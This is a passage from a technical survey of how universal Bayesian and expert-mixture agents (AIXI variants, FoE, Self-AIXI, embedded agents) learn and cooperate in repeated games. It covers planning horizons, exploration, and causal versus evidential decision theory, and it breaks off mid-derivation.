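Infinitely many experts cannot all have equal weights, so each expert i gets a prior weight wᵢ, and FoE explores experts in proportion to their weights. FoE must multiply an expert's losses by a larger number if it explores that expert less often, and with weights arbitrarily close to zero these numbers would have no limit.

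Poland and Hutter solve this by giving each expert an entering time, before which FoE ignores it. They slow the growth of the stretches to τ^(1/16) and let expert i enter at stretch wᵢ^(−16), when the length of a stretch reaches 1/wᵢ. An expert with weight 1/2 enters at stretch 65,536, and one with weight 1/4 at about stretch 4.3 billion. Only finitely many experts are active at any time, so a computer can run FoE if it can run the experts. An active expert with a low weight also has a handicap of ln(1/wᵢ) in step 3.

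The experts can then be all programs, with a program of L bits receiving weight 2^(−L), as in AIXI's prior. In the long run, the agent does at least as well on average as any computable policy would in its place. This holds whatever the other players are, including AIXI or a second FoE, and no prior has to contain them. A program that never gives its advice would stall the master, but FoE can stop each program after a number of steps that grows with time, such as 2ᵗ. This limit makes the whole agent computable and restricts its guarantee to policies that run within the limit.

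The drawback of FoE is that it learns slowly. For a program with weight w, the bound on its total loss contains a term of order w^(−22). If a good strategy takes 500 bits to write down, that term is 2^11,000. By comparison, a mixture agent whose true environment has a 500-bit program has a total prediction error of at most 500 · ln 2, or about 347. The mixture agent learns so much faster because it tests all its models on every percept, whereas FoE tests one expert at a time. Poland and Hutter concede that their bounds seem irrelevant in practice except for small classes. They also consider FoE too defensive, because it keeps spending a large share of its time on experts already known to be bad.

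FoE can be universal in this sense and still play badly, because the comparison always starts from FoE's own history. Poland and Hutter show that FoE is asymptotically optimal in a Markov decision process if some computable strategy can reach an ideal course of play from any position within a fixed number of steps. Tit for tat meets this condition, since it cooperates again after a single cooperation. They also describe a punishment that the agent can end at step t by behaving well for t steps in a row. A simple strategy could do this, but FoE explores too often and almost surely ends up punished forever.

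In Poland and Hutter's test games, FoE learned more slowly than a mixture agent but explored more thoroughly. Bouzy, Métivier and Pellier (2018), in *Hedging Algorithms and Repeated Matrix Games*, tested a related design, in which the experts are themselves learning algorithms, against various other learners. Each match was 100,000 rounds of a randomly generated game with payoffs from −9 to 9. The best combination of experts averaged 4.88 per round, while its two experts averaged 4.74 and 4.60 when entered as separate players.

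A master can do better than any of its experts. One of Bouzy and colleagues' combinations earned 5.61 against a greedy player that expects its opponent to repeat the last move, while none of the three experts earned more than about 4.4. But they found their best combinations by trying many on this kind of game, and only one of the master algorithms they tried worked well. That algorithm also improved when it chose between two copies of itself, so the advantage does not come only from having different experts. Their masters choose an expert every round. This does well on average over random games, but against tit for tat it would still favour a permanent defector over a permanent cooperator.

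### Mixtures whose models come and go

The same arithmetic can weight experts or models. Hedge, a widely used master algorithm, multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η · loss) after each round, where η is a learning rate. This update is Bayes' rule when the experts are forecasters, η is 1, and each forecaster's loss is minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, because the update then multiplies each weight by that probability.

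*Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents* (Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter, 2023) uses this connection to let an approximation of AIXI change its model class while it runs. In DynamicHedgeAIXI, a human operator supplies new models during the agent's life, and old ones drop out when memory runs short. A new model receives the weight it would have if it had predicted the past as well as the mixture did. If it joins two models that started with equal weights, it gets a third of the total, however long the history. A Bayesian agent that had included the model from the start would also have weighted it by how well it predicted that history.

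This is a practical way to handle an opponent that the agent has no model of. Someone could, at any time, have given a model of alternation to the two players who missed each other forever because neither had one. But that person would have had to notice the pattern first, and Yang-Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method shifts a huge burden of learning to the human expert.

Their main theorem compares the agent's value estimates with those of the best sequence of available models. The total squared error grows in proportion to the number of switches in the sequence and the logarithm of the number of models. The sequence may switch only to a model that has just arrived, so the bound does not cover an opponent who returns to earlier behavior unless the operator submits the old model again.

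The agent's mixture is exact, but its planning is not Bayes-optimal. The agent computes an action's value under each model, assuming it will afterwards follow that model's own policy, and averages these values. If each policy is optimal for its model, the agent plans as though it were about to learn which model is true, so it places no value on actions that would help it find out. For the player who weighs a permanent defector against suspicious tit for tat, with γ = 0.9, cooperating now is worth 9 and defecting 10 under the first model, and 27 and 25.3 under the second. The average favours cooperation only if suspicious tit for tat has a weight above 0.37, whereas a Bayes-optimal player will already test it at a weight of 0.061.

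Yang-Zhao and colleagues did not test the agent against other learners. The three tasks were driving a taxi on a small grid, controlling an epidemic in a network of 1,133 people, and playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that follows a fixed rule, repeating rock after winning with it and otherwise moving at random. A new model replaced the weakest one every 4,000 steps. The agent clearly outperformed two methods based on decision trees in the first two tasks. In rock-paper-scissors, it was less stable than one of them at first but eventually played optimally.

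Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2024), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, place several such agents in one environment. Each agent reports how much it values the possible joint actions, and a central mechanism carries out the one with the highest total value and charges each agent for the harm it causes the others. Ng and colleagues use Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to argue that the agents will approach a Nash equilibrium if they have a grain of truth. They think a steady supply of new models from the operator, written in an expressive logic, gives the agents a realistic chance of meeting this condition, but they do not prove it. The theorem also requires optimal planning, which the agent's shortcut does not provide.

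Ng and colleagues suggest minimising swap regret when the grain of truth is doubtful. Swap regret measures how much an agent would have gained by replacing every use of one action with another. If every player's average swap regret in a repeated game tends to zero, the frequencies of their joint moves approach a correlated equilibrium, even if no player has a correct model of the others. In such an equilibrium, a shared signal, like a traffic light, recommends a move to each player, and nobody gains by disobeying it.

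However, Arora and colleagues point out that swap regret also holds the opponent's moves fixed. In the prisoner's dilemma, replacing cooperation with defection always looks profitable, so agents that minimise swap regret over single moves learn to defect. Ng and colleagues mention that one could treat whole policies as the actions, so that the comparison would include the opponent's reactions. The number of policies is enormous, but they cite recent algorithms whose requirements grow only with the logarithm of the number of actions.

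*A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduces AIQI, a universal agent that mixes predictors of its own future reward instead of models of the world or ready-made policies. AIQI forecasts the discounted reward over the next H steps for each available action. It usually takes the action with the highest forecast, but with a small fixed probability it acts at random. Since it learns the outcome of a forecast only H steps later, it rotates through at least H separate mixtures, so that the results of each mixture's earlier forecasts are available before that mixture makes another.

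Kim and Lee prove that, for any ε > 0, AIQI can be set up so that, with probability one, it eventually stays within ε of the best value still attainable. The proof requires a grain of truth, meaning that each mixture must include the true probabilities of AIQI's own rewards, which depend on its future behaviour and on everyone else's. As with environment models, a reflective oracle supplies a large enough class. The guarantee doesn't cover value that past mistakes have put out of reach. If AIQI has two actions and acts at random in 2% of rounds, it defects by accident about once in a hundred rounds, so its cooperation with π_∞ would last about a hundred rounds.

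## Two universal learners in five repeated games

Poland and Hutter tested AIξ and FoE with small classes, against simple opponents and against each other.

### The players and the games

AIξ's models are all the players whose next move depends only on what both players did in the previous round. A round has four possible outcomes, so each model consists of four fixed probabilities of cooperating, one for each outcome. The prior is uniform, so AIξ forecasts by Laplace's rule, with a separate tally for each outcome. If an outcome has come up n times and the other player cooperated after k of them, AIξ expects cooperation with probability (k + 1)/(n + 2). For each outcome, the forecast starts at 1/2 and falls to 1/3 if the other player defects the first time, then to 1/4 if it defects again.

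AIξ chooses each move by searching all possible futures eight rounds ahead and adding up the rewards without discounting. Each player has two moves, so each extra round multiplies the number of futures by four, and eight rounds have 65,536 possible futures.

AIξ doesn't know the payoffs at first, so it averages over the possible values of any outcome it hasn't seen. Poland and Hutter express payoffs as losses. The real losses lie between 0 and 4, but AIξ also considers a loss of −16 possible. If it gives the six values 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and −16 equal probability, an unseen outcome has an expected loss of −1, which is lower than any real loss. AIξ therefore seeks out new outcomes until it knows the whole payoff table. Poland and Hutter added this incentive by hand because an agent that looks only eight rounds ahead would otherwise explore too little to give interesting results.

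FoE chooses among 16 experts, one for each of the 2⁴ ways to assign a definite move to each of the four outcomes. Poland and Hutter mostly report results for a faster version than the one in their theorem. This version learns from every stretch, including those in which it does not explore, and stretch τ lasts τ^0.24 rounds. Matches lasted 20,000 rounds if FoE took part and usually 100 otherwise. They ran a match ten times if either player randomised.

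In three of the five games, a player can cooperate or defect. The table gives the player's own payoff.

| Game | Both defect | Only the other cooperates | Only the player cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 4 | 0 | 3 |
| Stag hunt | 2 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Chicken | 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 |

In the stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can chase rabbits alone. Poland and Hutter describe chicken as a game between two co-authors who each hope the other will write the paper. Taking turns earns them an average of 2.5, more than the 2 from constant cooperation, but each would most prefer to always defect while the other writes.

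The fourth game is battle of the sexes, in which a couple choose between the theatre and the pub. Each player earns 4 if they meet at that player's favourite place, 2 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they go to different places. The last game is matching pennies, in which the winner earns 4.

The next table summarises the results. A player dominates in chicken if it mostly defects while the other cooperates, and in battle of the sexes if both players mostly go to the place it prefers. A stubborn opponent gives way only after the agent has insisted for three rounds in a row.

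| Game | AIξ against fixed opponents | FoE against fixed opponents | AIξ against FoE | AIξ against AIξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Cooperates with tit for tat and two-tit-for-tat, but not three-tit-for-tat | Learns to cooperate with all three, slowly | Mostly mutual defection | Identical moves; no cooperation if one searches deeper |
| Stag hunt | Cooperates with two-tit-for-tat only at depth 9, and not with three-tit-for-tat | Learns to cooperate with both | Mutual cooperation in almost half the runs | Identical moves |
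| Chicken | Adapts to an alternating player, yields to a stubborn one | Adapts to an alternating player, dominates a stubborn one | AIξ usually dominates | Identical moves; the deeper searcher dominates |
| Battle of the sexes | Adapts to an alternating player, yields to a stubborn one | Adapts to an alternating player, dominates a stubborn one | AIξ always dominates | They take turns |
| Matching pennies | Exploits an alternating player | Exploits an alternating player | Even, after a small early gain for AIξ | The matcher always wins, unless something breaks the symmetry |

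### Opponents who make the agent wait

Two-tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then cooperates only if the agent cooperated in the last two rounds, while three-tit-for-tat requires three. In the prisoner's dilemma, AIξ learned after only a few exploratory moves to cooperate with tit for tat and two-tit-for-tat, and to defect against a random player. It never learned to cooperate with three-tit-for-tat.

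Neither of the more demanding opponents is in AIξ's class, because both remember more than one round. The class does contain players who respond to a cooperation with a fixed probability p, so that the agent waits 1/p rounds on average. With p = 1/2 the average wait is two rounds, as with two-tit-for-tat. For three-tit-for-tat p should be 1/3. (Poland and Hutter give about 0.57, which would make the average wait less than two rounds.)

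Three-tit-for-tat is well worth cooperating with, even over eight rounds. Suppose both players have been defecting. An agent that knew it was playing three-tit-for-tat would cooperate for three rounds and earn nothing, cooperate for four more and earn 3 in each, then defect in the last round and earn 4. Its total would be 16, compared with 8 for defecting throughout.

AIξ has to discover this, and the discovery does not look worthwhile to an agent with a short horizon. Suppose that AIξ knows the payoffs, looks only two rounds ahead, and is sure that mutual defection leads to more defection. Cooperating now lowers its payoff by 1. In the second round it will defect, earning 4 instead of 1 if the other player cooperates. Its expected gain from cooperating once is therefore 3p − 1, where p is now the probability that the other player cooperates after AIξ alone has cooperated.

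Before the first test p is 1/2, and the expected gain is 1/2. After one defection in reply p is 1/3, so a second test only breaks even, and after two it would lose 1/4. Cooperating twice in a row looks worse still, because AIξ must choose its second move before it sees the reply to the first. That reply will be a defection with probability 1/2, and the second cooperation will then succeed with probability 1/3. If the reply is cooperation, AIξ has no evidence yet that its move affects what follows. The second cooperation therefore has an expected benefit of 3 · 1/2 · 1/3 = 1/2, but it gives up 1. An agent with this horizon never makes the three cooperations in a row that would win its opponent over.

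A longer horizon helps, and a simpler agent with only two models shows by how much. It gives weight w to three-tit-for-tat and the rest to a permanent defector. A test takes four cooperations, since the agent has to choose its fourth move before it sees whether the first three have worked. Over eight rounds it earns 16 against three-tit-for-tat and 4 against the defector, so it is worthwhile if

16w + 4(1 − w) > 8

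or w > 1/3. With a horizon of h rounds the condition is w > 2/(h − 2). The same calculation for the other opponents and for the stag hunt gives the minimum weights below, always starting from mutual defection.

| Possible opponent | Prisoner's dilemma, 8 rounds | Prisoner's dilemma, 9 rounds | Stag hunt, 8 rounds | Stag hunt, 9 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 8% | 7% | 22% | 18% |
| Two-tit-for-tat | 21% | 19% | 43% | 38% |
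| Three-tit-for-tat | 33% | 29% | 67% | 57% |

The stag hunt is harder because mutual defection gives each player a payoff of 2, so a failed test loses more and a successful one gains less. AIξ learned to cooperate with two-tit-for-tat in this game at a depth of nine but not at eight. The two-model agent shows how looking one round further ahead could change the decision, although its beliefs differ from AIξ's.

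Searching deeper soon becomes impossible. If the agent gives three-tit-for-tat a weight of 10%, the test looks worthwhile only with a horizon of more than 22 rounds, and at 1% the horizon must exceed 202. Poland and Hutter argue that the probability AIξ assigns to success falls exponentially with the number of moves it has to make first, so the necessary depth grows exponentially. The computation also grows exponentially with the depth, and a search of 22 rounds already covers about 18 trillion futures.

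FoE avoids this calculation because the expert in control keeps playing for the whole stretch, even if the early rounds go badly. Once a stretch lasts five rounds, a permanent cooperator earns 6 against a three-tit-for-tat player that starts out defecting, and a permanent defector earns 5. With lengths rounded down, FoE reaches five-round stretches after about 2,800 rounds. It can therefore learn to cooperate with three-tit-for-tat and more demanding opponents, but this takes thousands of rounds, compared with a handful for AIξ when AIξ succeeds.

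### Plans that change every round

An agent that always looks eight rounds ahead has another difficulty, because the end of its plan moves one round later every time it acts. *Time Consistent Discounting* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) illustrates the problem with an agent that can collect a reward only once. The reward is 1/2 if it collects in the first step, 2/3 in the second, 3/4 in the third, and so on. With a horizon of two steps, the agent first plans to wait one step and collect 2/3. In the second step, the 3/4 is within its horizon, so it waits again. It keeps waiting forever and earns nothing. An agent that discounts geometrically with γ = 0.9 waits twice and then collects 3/4, as it planned from the start.

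Lattimore and Hutter prove that an agent keeps to its plans in every environment exactly when the weights it gives to future rewards stay in the same proportions as it ages. Geometric discounting and a fixed lifetime meet this condition. A moving horizon doesn't, because a reward nine rounds away has no weight now and full weight in the next round. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015) describes such inconsistency as bad planning by an agent that wrongly predicts its own actions.

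Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*, observed the same kind of postponement in a simulation, but there hyperbolic discounting caused it. Their agent knew its environment completely. It could take a reward of 4 at any step, or earn 1,000 by passing up the small reward for six consecutive steps. With one setting of the discount function, it planned at each of 200 steps to take the small reward once more and begin the long sequence at the next step. It earned 792, while the best policy would have earned 33,000.

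A fixed lifetime would avoid the problem, but *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* says that people often cannot set one in advance, because how long they are willing to run an agent depends on how good its results are. It describes the choice of horizon as the only significant arbitrary element in AIξ. In the simulations, planning to the end of a 100-round match was also far beyond the capacity of any computer.

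As a compromise, Poland and Hutter had AIξ search eight rounds ahead, then seven, and so on down to two, before starting again at eight. Within each cycle, AIξ always plans for the same final round, so it has no reason to break off a test merely because that round has moved. The cycle stops at two because a greedy agent would interrupt a run of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. When AIξ searches two rounds ahead, it still plans to defect in the last round, but a new cycle begins before it gets there.

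This variant always did better than the moving horizon. In the stag hunt, AIξ with a moving horizon failed to learn to cooperate with two-tit-for-tat even at depth nine. Lattimore and Hutter remark that programs for games such as chess routinely use moving horizons and rarely have problems as a result, presumably because few such games reward putting off a goal indefinitely. A moving horizon is more likely to cause problems when the agent tests an opponent that is slow to respond, since the test lowers the agent's reward in every round and brings no benefit unless the agent completes it.

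### Learning fast or holding out

AIξ draws conclusions from only a few rounds, which gives it an advantage against FoE. In chicken, FoE starts out playing almost at random. AIξ soon learns that defecting earns more against such a player, and once it defects steadily, FoE does best to cooperate, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0. In a minority of runs, FoE happened to defect often enough early on that AIξ cooperated instead. In battle of the sexes, AIξ dominated in every run.

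Against a stubborn opponent, the same readiness is a weakness, because AIξ concludes too early that its opponent will never yield. In chicken, giving way for eight rounds earns 8, while holding out earns nothing for three rounds and then 4 in each of the next five, for a total of 20. In battle of the sexes, the difference is smaller. Holding out earns 20 over eight rounds and giving way earns 16, while over six rounds each earns 12. In that game, even an agent that knew its opponent would see a benefit from holding out only at the two deepest settings of AIξ's search cycle.

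FoE outlasts these opponents. In a companion paper with slightly different payoffs for chicken, Poland and Hutter report that it eventually dominated any opponent who yields after a fixed number of defections, however large, but still yielded to the mixture agent. They doubt that any balance between exploring and exploiting is best against all opponents. The simulations are limited evidence for such a broad claim, but the reasoning behind it doesn't depend on them. Holding out in chicken lowers a player's payoff by 1 in every round, and early on an opponent who will yield after three rounds looks the same as one who never will. Whether to keep holding out therefore depends on how likely each kind of opponent was at the start.

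Neither kind of learner reliably came to cooperate with another learner. In the prisoner's dilemma, two FoEs usually ended up defecting against each other. AIξ and FoE tended to do the same when paired, though they sometimes learned to cooperate after one or two of the four possible outcomes of a round. In the stag hunt, where a player who expects cooperation has no reason to defect, both pairings reached mutual cooperation in almost half the runs.

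Ten runs are too few to estimate such a frequency precisely. If "almost half" means four in ten, the true rate could plausibly lie between about 12% and 74%. Many results also appear only as curves, and the curve for AIξ and FoE in the stag hunt averages only the runs in which they cooperated. The contrast between the two agents against fixed opponents is better supported, because it recurs in several games and has a clear mechanism.

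### Two copies of the same agent

Two copies of AIξ with the same search depth make the same move in every round of a symmetric game, like the two players who always missed each other under fictitious play. Poland and Hutter found that the copies did not learn correctly as a result.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two copies of AIξ always make the same move, so neither finds out how the other responds to a lone defection or a lone cooperation. AIξ's class has no model of a player whose move always equals the agent's own current move. In every model it does have, the other player's move depends on the previous round. If both copies defect in one round and cooperate in the next, each therefore takes the switch as evidence that the other player answers mutual defection with cooperation, which makes defecting look more attractive than it is.

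Poland and Hutter tried breaking the symmetry between the two copies by giving one a lookahead depth of nine. In the prisoner's dilemma, neither copy then learned to cooperate. In chicken, the copy that looked further ahead dominated. In matching pennies, copies with equal depths always showed the same side, so the matcher won every round, but when the depths differed, both learned to alternate.

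Two copies avoided this problem in battle of the sexes and learned to take turns, probably because they prefer different places. If both break an initial tie by choosing the action listed first, they go to the same place and one earns 4 while the other earns 2, so their records differ from the first round on.

For some simpler learners, mirrored moves lead to cooperation. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2024), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, study bandit learners, which record only the average reward from each of their own actions and do not know that another player exists. Let s_C be the share of a learner's cooperations that the other player matched with a cooperation, and s_D the share of its defections that the other matched with a defection. With the payoffs used here, cooperation has earned 3s_C on average and defection 4 − 3s_D. Cooperation therefore looks better when

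s_C + s_D > 4/3

If the players move independently with fixed probabilities, the two shares tend to add up to 1, and defection looks better. If they always make the same move, the shares add up to 2. Douglas and colleagues prove that two identical deterministic bandit learners that try each action at least once always end up preferring cooperation, whatever the exact payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Two learners that keep choosing at random in a fixed fraction of rounds end up preferring defection.

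Two learners can sometimes cooperate without being exact copies of each other. Douglas and colleagues simulated pairs of standard deterministic learners with different exploration settings, and 41% of about 73,000 games ended in cooperation. When one learner started up to 99 rounds before the other, 38% of 71,000 games did. *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023) gives a theoretical account of cooperation between Q-learners, which estimate the long-run value of each action from experience. The Q-learners in that paper also occasionally act at random.

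After a round of mutual cooperation, a bandit learner credits its own cooperation with the whole reward of 3, although its move did not cause the other player's. AIξ treats the other player's current move as independent of its own, so it always counts cooperating as a loss of 1 in the current round. Both assumptions are reasonable against a stranger, but against an exact copy the bandit learner's cruder method gives the right answer, because the copy will make the same move.

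### Later contests

Nobody appears to have published a replication of these experiments. Later tournaments have compared many other learners in repeated games, and the results depend heavily on which learners take part. According to Bouzy and colleagues, Q-learning did best in a tournament by Zawadzki, and fictitious play did best in one by Airiau. In an earlier tournament by Bouzy, other algorithms did best, and which ones did best depended on the type of game. Bouzy and colleagues point out that adding or removing one player can reverse the ranking of two others, so in their own experiments they eliminate the weakest players one by one. Unlike AIξ, none of the basic learners they entered plans ahead with a mixture of opponent models.

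Their review does identify two changes that improved learners in general. One was to keep separate estimates for each outcome of the previous round, which AIξ already does. The other was to give recent rounds more weight. AIξ's version of Laplace's rule counts every round equally, which suits a player whose probabilities never change but makes AIξ slow to adapt to one that is learning. For example, if the other player cooperates after the first 98 rounds of mutual cooperation and defects after the next 50, AIξ still expects cooperation after another such round with a probability of 99/150, or 66%.

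*Learning in Repeated Games* (2014) compares eight algorithms, each playing a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Only a model-based learner and S++, which chooses among experts, learned quickly enough for the later games with people. One fast learner learned to defect rather than cooperate with its own copy, although it soon did well against some other algorithms.

The experiment closest to Poland and Hutter's uses the same class of opponents and the same uniform prior. In *Monte Carlo Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Won and colleagues (2012) drew 1,000 possible opponents from the prior and computed in advance a nearly optimal policy against their mixture. They tested this policy in the prisoner's dilemma, where a lone defector receives 5, against another 1,000 opponents drawn from the same prior. The table gives average total rewards over 300 rounds.

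| Player | Average total reward |
|---|---|
| Optimal policy for each known opponent | 943 |
| Omega tit for tat, a tournament winner | 936 |
| Bayesian planner | 928 |
| Q-learning | 842 |
| Pavlov, which repeats a move that did well and changes one that did badly | 742 |
| Tit for tat | 661 |

The planner lost less than 2% of the possible reward by not knowing its opponent. These are ideal conditions for a mixture agent, since the opponents never learn and are drawn from its prior. Wang and colleagues warn against expecting the same success in tournaments, where opponents are not random. Even in these ideal conditions, the planner's advantage holds only on average. Against one opponent, which usually responded to a lone cooperation by cooperating and seldom cooperated after a lone defection, the planner earned 596 and Q-learning earned 659.

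## Agents that predict their own actions as well as those of others

Two copies of AIξ make the same move in every round of a symmetric game but cannot learn this, because a mixture agent never treats its own action as evidence about the other player. An agent that also predicts its own actions can use them as evidence. If it thinks the other player may reason as it does, deciding to cooperate gives it a reason to expect the other player to cooperate too.

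### From environments to universes

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans, Rajai Nasser and colleagues, develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions as well as those of others. Its models are universes instead of environments. A universe λ gives the probability of each action and each percept, so it generates the whole history. A universe in which every history has positive probability can be split into a policy, λ(a | h), and an environment, λ(e | h, a).

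An embedded Bayesian agent spreads its prior over universes. It updates the weights twice in each step, once when it acts and once when it receives a percept:

w(λ | h, a) = w(λ | h) · λ(a | h) / ρ(a | h)

w(λ | h, a, e) = w(λ | h, a) · λ(e | h, a) / ρ(e | h, a)

The agent's mixture of universes, ρ, predicts both its next action, ρ(a | h), and the percept that will follow, ρ(e | h, a), given the history h. The agent updates ρ on its own actions as well as on percepts, whereas an ordinary mixture agent updates only on percepts. It then follows the policy with the highest expected reward under its forecast of percepts. This forecast must be defined even for actions the agent does not expect to take, so ρ must give every history positive probability. Including one universe in which all actions and percepts are random is enough to ensure this.

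The first update matters only if the prior links policies to environments. If the weight of each universe is the product of its policy's weight and its environment's weight, learning about one gives no information about the other, and the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary mixture agent. Meulemans and colleagues call a prior that links the two "coupled".

The merging theorem also applies to these agents. If the class contains the true universe, the agent learns to predict its own actions as well as its percepts. But the true universe now includes the agent's policy, which depends on its prior, so changing the prior also changes the universe that the prior has to contain.

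### Self-AIXI and joint AIXI

Two earlier designs also predict their own actions. One is Self-AIXI, which Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023. It has one mixture over environments and another over policies that it might be following. It takes the action with the highest value, assuming it will then act as the second mixture predicts. This forecast replaces most of the search through future actions. Each action improves a little on the forecast, and the policy mixture can learn to expect these improvements. Once the forecast includes one step of planning, planning one more step amounts to planning two steps ahead, and so on.

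Catt et al. proved that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI's behaviour under two strong assumptions. The first is that the agent's own policy belongs to the class of policies it considers. They gave no class with this property, but Wyeth et al. and Meulemans et al. have since used reflective oracles to construct one. The second limits the loss the agent expects from following its self-model instead of the optimal policy. Roughly, this loss must not be much greater after an action the agent avoids than after the actions it usually takes.

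In *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, Wyeth (2025) objects that the second assumption nearly amounts to the conclusion, and gives an example in which the assumption fails. An agent that swims well wants to reach a nearby island, but it would rather stay on shore than drown. AIXI would jump in, because it plans to swim. A self-predicting agent has to predict whether it will swim once it is in the water. If reaching the island is worth 1, staying 0.6 and drowning 0, it jumps in only if it assigns a probability above 0.6 to swimming. If it assigns a lower probability, it stays on shore and never finds out that it would have swum.

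Meulemans and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can occur with a universal prior. For any fixed number of planning steps, some reference computer and computable environment exist for which the agent never comes to act optimally given its own beliefs, even with a grain of truth. The agent does converge if the number of planning steps grows without limit.

An agent can also benefit from distrusting itself. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear site, where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into these rooms, each time planning to behave properly. A robot that predicts its own actions can learn to stay out because its plans fail there.

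Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter studied in 2025, replaces the two mixtures with a single universal mixture over the whole sequence of actions and percepts. It has the same problem with itself that AIXI has with other AIXIs, because the mixture contains only sequences whose probabilities a program can approximate from below, and the agent's own choices are not among them. Wyeth and Hutter show that for some incomputable sequences of actions, the mixture never learns to predict the percepts, even though the percepts follow a computable rule given the actions. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever choose such actions. They also prove a weak convergence result for a renormalised mixture.

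A reflective oracle solves the problem, because the agent's policy then belongs to the class. It also makes the choice between one mixture and two less important. A program with the oracle can compute the environment formed by the joint mixture's percept forecasts, so Self-AIXI's class includes that environment. Conversely, Self-AIXI's two mixtures together form a universe in the joint agent's class. Wyeth concludes that the probabilities the two agents assign to any history differ by at most a constant factor. An agent with separate mixtures can therefore come close to learning that it is part of its environment, and an agent with a joint mixture can learn that it is separate from it.

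### What an action reveals about the other player

In a repeated game with visible moves, the percept is the other player's move b. The players choose at the same time and independently, so within a universe the probability of b depends only on the history. The mixture's forecast can nevertheless depend on the agent's own move a:

ρ(b | h, a) = Σ_λ w(λ | h, a) · λ(b | h)

The move a appears only in the weights, so it is evidence about which universe the agent is in but does not affect b in any universe.

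An agent might give equal weight to two possible universes. In the first, each player cooperates with probability 0.9, and in the second with probability 0.1. Before considering its own move, the agent expects the other player to cooperate with probability 0.5. Cooperating would raise the weight of the first universe to 0.9, and its forecast of the other player's cooperation would rise to 0.9 · 0.9 + 0.1 · 0.1 = 0.82. Defecting would lower the forecast to 0.18.

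A causal calculation treats the agent's move as set from outside, so the move provides no evidence about the universe. The weights therefore stay at w(λ | h) and the forecast stays at 0.5. With the payoffs used so far, the two calculations give different best moves.

| | Chance that the other cooperates | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditioning on the agent's move | 0.82 after cooperating, 0.18 after defecting | 2.46 | 1.54 |
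| Setting the agent's move from outside | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 |

### The prisoner's dilemma between near-copies

More generally, suppose the other player matches the agent's move with probability p, whichever move the agent makes. Cooperating earns 3 if the moves match and 0 if they do not. Defecting earns 1 if they match and 4 if they do not. The expected payoffs are

cooperating: 3p

defecting: p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 3p

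Cooperating is better than defecting when p is above 2/3. At p = 0.9, for example, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting is worth 1.3. Any p above 2/3 also makes the two shares of matched moves add up to more than 4/3, which is the condition that Douglas and colleagues' bandit learners meet without knowing that another player exists.

In the causal calculation, the other player cooperates with some probability q that does not depend on the agent's move. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 3q + 1, so defecting is always better, even if the other player is an exact copy.

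Philosophers have argued for decades about which calculation is right. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best expected effects. Its defenders point out that the agent's move has no effect on the other player's. The agent earns 1 more by defecting whatever the other player does, so a friend who could see the other player's move would advise defection in either case. The defenders also compare this to a case where a gene causes both lung disease and a liking for cigarettes, and smoking itself is harmless. Giving up cigarettes would be evidence that one lacks the gene, but it would not change one's genes, so conditioning on one's own action seems plainly wrong. They argue that if agents who cooperate with their copies end up richer, it is because their partners cooperated, and that each agent could have earned 4 instead of 3 by defecting.

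Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Its defenders reply that nobody can get the payoff of 4, because two deterministic copies with the same history make the same move. Either both get 3 or both get 1, and the friend's advice would leave both with 1. In the smoking case, an evidential reasoner who already knows that they like cigarettes learns nothing more about their genes from lighting one, so they have no reason to stop. Meulemans and colleagues also cite Arif Ahmed, who constructs cases in which causal reasoners make choices that are inconsistent over time and evidential reasoners do not.

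Much of the dispute depends on what the agent is choosing. A designer who writes one program for both players causes both of their moves, so under both theories the designer should make the program cooperate. If the choice is only an event inside one machine, it does not affect the other machine in time. Wolfgang Spohn, whose dependency equilibria influenced Meulemans and colleagues, takes an intermediate position that allows for causal links between the players' decision processes.

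Meulemans and colleagues give two reasons for using the evidential calculation. It allows kinds of cooperation that causal agents cannot achieve, and it suits current machine-learning models, which estimate conditional probabilities and do not easily represent interventions. These reasons would not persuade someone who thinks that a rational agent defects, because the first is a reason to welcome the theory's results and the second concerns what is practical to build.

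### Cooperation that survives learning

Even an agent that accepts the evidential calculation may not cooperate for long, because as it learns, its own move may stop being strong evidence about the other player's. This happens in the example with two universes if two identical agents hold those beliefs and care only about the current round. Both cooperate in round 1, which raises the odds on the first universe to 81 to 1. In round 2, a defection would be only weak evidence for the second universe and would lower the forecast of the other player's cooperation only from 0.90 to 0.82, so defecting is worth about 3.46 and cooperating 2.70. Both defect, which brings the odds back to even, and in round 3 both cooperate again. They alternate forever, although neither universe predicts this pattern.

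Cooperation can last if the agent thinks that the other player may be running the same policy. In an example from Meulemans and colleagues, the agent gives probability α to the hypothesis that the other player is an exact copy. Otherwise, it assumes the other player's policy is an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies. Again the agent cares only about the current round. Let c be its current probability that the other player is a copy. Cooperating gains 2 against a copy, because it earns 3 instead of 1, and costs 1 against anyone else. The agent therefore cooperates when 2c > 1 − c, or c > 1/3. (Meulemans and colleagues use payoffs of 2 for mutual cooperation and 3 for a lone defection, which raise the threshold to 1/2.)

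Every round in which the players make the same move is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the prior probability that a randomly drawn policy would have made all the moves so far. If the players are copies, their record requires only one such policy, and if they are not, it requires two. Bayes' rule gives

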